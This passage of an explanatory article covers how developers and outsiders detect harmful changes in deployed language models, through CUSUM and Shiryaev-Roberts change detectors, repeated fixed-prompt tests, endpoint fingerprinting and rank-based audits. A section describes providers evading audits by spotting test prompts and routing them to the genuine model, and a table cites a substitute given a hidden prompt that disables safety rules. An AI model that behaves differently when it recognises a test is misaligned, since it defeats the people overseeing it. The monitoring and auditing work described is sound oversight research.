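The developer also has to keep a second version running, with its own prompt and settings. People in the holdback group miss safety fixes unless the developer applies them to both versions, and each fix makes the old version a less exact reference. New customers need random assignment too, or the holdback group will eventually contain only long-standing users.

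A holdback would detect a bug like Anthropic's only if it had its own servers and routing, but differences between that setup and the main one could then cause false alarms. If the developer makes several changes while the holdback is running, the comparison shows their combined effect but not which one caused the harm.

A canary is therefore better for any change that can go through one. A holdback seems most worthwhile for harms that take months to develop, such as emotional dependence, because a canary usually ends too soon to detect them.

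### Looking for a change at an unknown moment

Without a control group, the developer can compare the current harm rate with the past one. In a canary, the change happens at release, so the betting score starts then. After a full release, the harm rate could rise at any time.

Suppose reviewers check a random 10,000 conversations a day and normally find one harmful conversation on average. A bet that this has doubled to two multiplies the score each day by

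$$L = \frac{2^c}{e},$$

where $c$ is that day's count and $e$ is about 2.718. The multiplier is 0.37 on a day with no harmful conversations, 0.74 with one, 1.47 with two, 2.94 with three and 5.89 with four.

This score tends to shrink on normal days. After 100 of them it would typically be about 0.00000000000005, and if the harm then doubled, the score would need about 80 days just to climb back to 1. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum") avoids this by starting again from 1 whenever the score has fallen below it:

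$$M_n = L_n \times \max(M_{n-1},\, 1).$$

The related Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds 1 to the previous day's score before multiplying. In the next table, the harm rate doubles at the start of day 6.

| Day | Harmful conversations | Score without restarts | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.47 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.08 | 2.5 |
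| 5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.16 | 1.47 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.47 | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 6.0 | 55 | 197 |
| 11 | 2 | 8.8 | 81 | 291 |
| 12 | 2 | 12.9 | 120 | 430 |

With an alarm threshold of 100, Shiryaev-Roberts raises an alarm on day 10 and CUSUM on day 12. The CUSUM score last restarted on day 6, which suggests that the change began around then. Engineers can compare that date with their deployment records, a connection that Anthropic was slow to make.

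Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain how often such rules raise false alarms. Suppose a new gambler arrives every day with $1 and bets from then on that the harm has doubled. The Shiryaev-Roberts score is the gamblers' total money, and the CUSUM score is the richest gambler's money. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so after $n$ days the gamblers together have on average the $n$ dollars they brought. A rule that raises an alarm when the score reaches 100 dollars must therefore run for at least 100 days on average before a false alarm. An e-detector is any score whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is no more than the expected number of days so far, whenever the team stops.

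This guarantee is weaker than a canary's, because the developer accepts occasional false alarms and chooses only the average time between them. Shin and colleagues point out that a detector can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, if the gamblers' starting money totals $1. However, the later the change comes, the longer such a detector takes to react.

Allowing fewer false alarms also delays real ones. In this example, CUSUM needs roughly 12 days to detect a doubling with a threshold of 100 and 18 days with a threshold of 1,000. The table's alarms came sooner because the counts after the change happened to be above average. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev-Roberts when both rules use the same threshold, since it always raises an alarm at least as early as CUSUM. CUSUM could use a lower threshold, but calculating one requires detailed knowledge of how the data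 normally behave.

E-detectors also work for scores that don't follow a standard probability distribution. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins over eight basketball seasons, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the average time between false alarms to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The test detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A developer could monitor a daily severity score the same way.

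The developer still has to know the normal rate. If the usual average is 1.2 harmful conversations a day instead of the assumed 1, the expected multiplier is 1.22 and the limit on false alarms no longer holds. Calculating the bet from the highest rate the developer would consider normal is safer but slows detection. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where the data's distribution is unknown both before and after the change.

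After a full release, a change in who uses the model is often a bigger problem than a lack of data. If the developer could grade all one million conversations a day and update the score every hour, CUSUM would detect a doubling of the harm rate in about six hours while averaging at least a year between false alarms. But a holiday that raised the rate by 49%, as in the earlier example, would also trigger an alarm within about three days. The input-shift tests described earlier can help identify the cause.

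### Asking the same questions on a schedule

A developer can hold the traffic mix constant by sending the same prompts to the model every hour or day. These prompts should go through the same routing and servers as users' requests, because an evaluation on separate test servers would have missed Anthropic's routing bug.

Even when the prompts stay the same, other things that affect a model's answers can change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which tracked answers to repeated political questions, points out that a chatbot with web search can change its answers because the news has changed. In that study, a single mid-month change to Mistral's system accounted for most of a rise in its measured drift.

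The choice of questions matters even more, as a dispute about ChatGPT showed in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The original test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and many people took this as proof that the model had lost its ability.

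But all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, reports a second test with 500 composite numbers, none with a prime factor below 30. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so each did well on one set and badly on the other. The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version reliably checked for factors.

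Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. This drop may not reflect a real loss of ability, because their composites were easier than those in the reply. If the March version still recognized about 98% of the primes, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. About two-thirds of composites in that range are even or end in 5, so it may have recognized mainly the obvious ones.

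The June version had still changed in ways that could matter to users. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version also added text around its code, which could break software that ran the output directly, even if the code was correct. A developer who monitors fixed prompts needs questions whose correct answers are not all the same, and should record the style and length of answers as well as the score.

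The developer also needs to know how much answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answer differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

### Fingerprinting an endpoint

An endpoint is the address where software sends requests to a model. The company that runs it can change the model or the servers without changing the address. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for such changes from outside the company.

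Each fingerprint consists of 800 requests for answers of a few tokens (short pieces of text), with many requests repeating the same prompts. The system converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each prompt, it then compares the current answers with an earlier set using the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

which is twice the average distance between an old answer $X$ and a new answer $Y$, minus the average distances within each set. If every old answer were at 0 on a line and every new answer at 1, the result would be 2. If half the answers in each set were at 0 and half at 1, it would be 0.

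The system adds up the distances for all the prompts, then pools the old and new answers and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a total distance at least as large as the actual one. The system combines the p-values from successive fingerprints into a running measure of evidence. When this measure passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

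Leshin and colleagues tested the system by secretly altering a model on their own server. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and a lower-precision copy at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small reduction in temperature (the setting for randomness) from 0.7 to 0.6. They don't report a long-run false-alarm rate, which would be useful because every comparison uses the same baseline. If that baseline were unusual by chance, every later fingerprint would look a little different from it.

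In November 2025, they monitored several companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, showed no changes, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December, the system flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

Cheaper methods can detect even smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, and the test could detect one additional training step. They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

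*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes from a model's answers alone. It searches for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model can make its answers to such a prompt strongly favor one of the two. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones.

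A fingerprint this sensitive could change after a harmless software update, yet stay the same when a model became more likely to encourage a delusion after 20 messages. The behavioral shift audit described earlier, which compares graded answers, seems better for detecting harm if its prompts cover the behavior. A change in the fingerprint is useful mainly as a signal to rerun such tests.

### Providers that recognize the test

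A company that wanted to hide a change could look for test prompts and send them to the original model. An unusual prompt that arrives every hour is easy to recognize. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, try to avoid detection by sending ordinary questions from real conversations, each only once.

The test requires a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, it gets one answer from the provider and 100 from the trusted copy. It scores every answer by how unlikely the trusted copy is to produce its words, then ranks the provider's answer among the trusted copy's 100. If the models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If too many of the provider's answers rank near one end, the provider is probably serving something different.

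Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that sent only some requests to a substitute model. The table shows the chance of detecting the substitution, averaged over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. The test had a 5% false-alarm limit, so an average near 5% means it detected almost no substitution.

| Substitute | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden prompt that disables safety rules | 86–90% |
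| Llama 3.2 3B, stored at 4-bit precision | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% |
| Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% |

Storing a model at lower precision saves memory but can make it less accurate. None of the methods Zhu and colleagues compared reliably detected the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma.

They also compared their test with the one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which is based on the characters in the answers. For Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the older test reported a difference in every trial, and theirs did in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and restoring it lowered the older test's rate to 21%.

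Zhu and colleagues haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider could predict which prompts would give unusual ranks and send those to the genuine model. Outsiders also can't use the method to audit a closed model, such as Claude, because they have no trusted copy to compare it with.

### What outsiders can establish

Anyone with access to an endpoint can show that its answers to certain prompts have changed, and roughly when. If the model is open-weight, they can also check whether the provider's answers match those of a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes between comparing overall patterns in the answers and stricter checks in which the provider and the trusted copy use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The stricter checks need more cooperation from the provider.

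Outsiders can't measure a harm rate without a representative sample of conversations, and they can't tell how many users a change affected. A lack of alarms also doesn't rule out a fault. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a fingerprint of 800 requests would have included only about six misrouted ones, too few to change the overall pattern much. A test through the API can also miss faults in a company's own apps, and would have missed the Claude Code problems of April 2026.

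User complaints cover far more situations than any set of test prompts, but outsiders don't know how many satisfied users stayed silent. When people complained in 2023 that GPT-4 had got worse, many observers thought the novelty had worn off, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's users made similar complaints in 2025 and were right. The most useful complaint includes the prompt, the answers before and after the change, and the time of each request. The company can then look up what it had deployed that day and which server handled the request.
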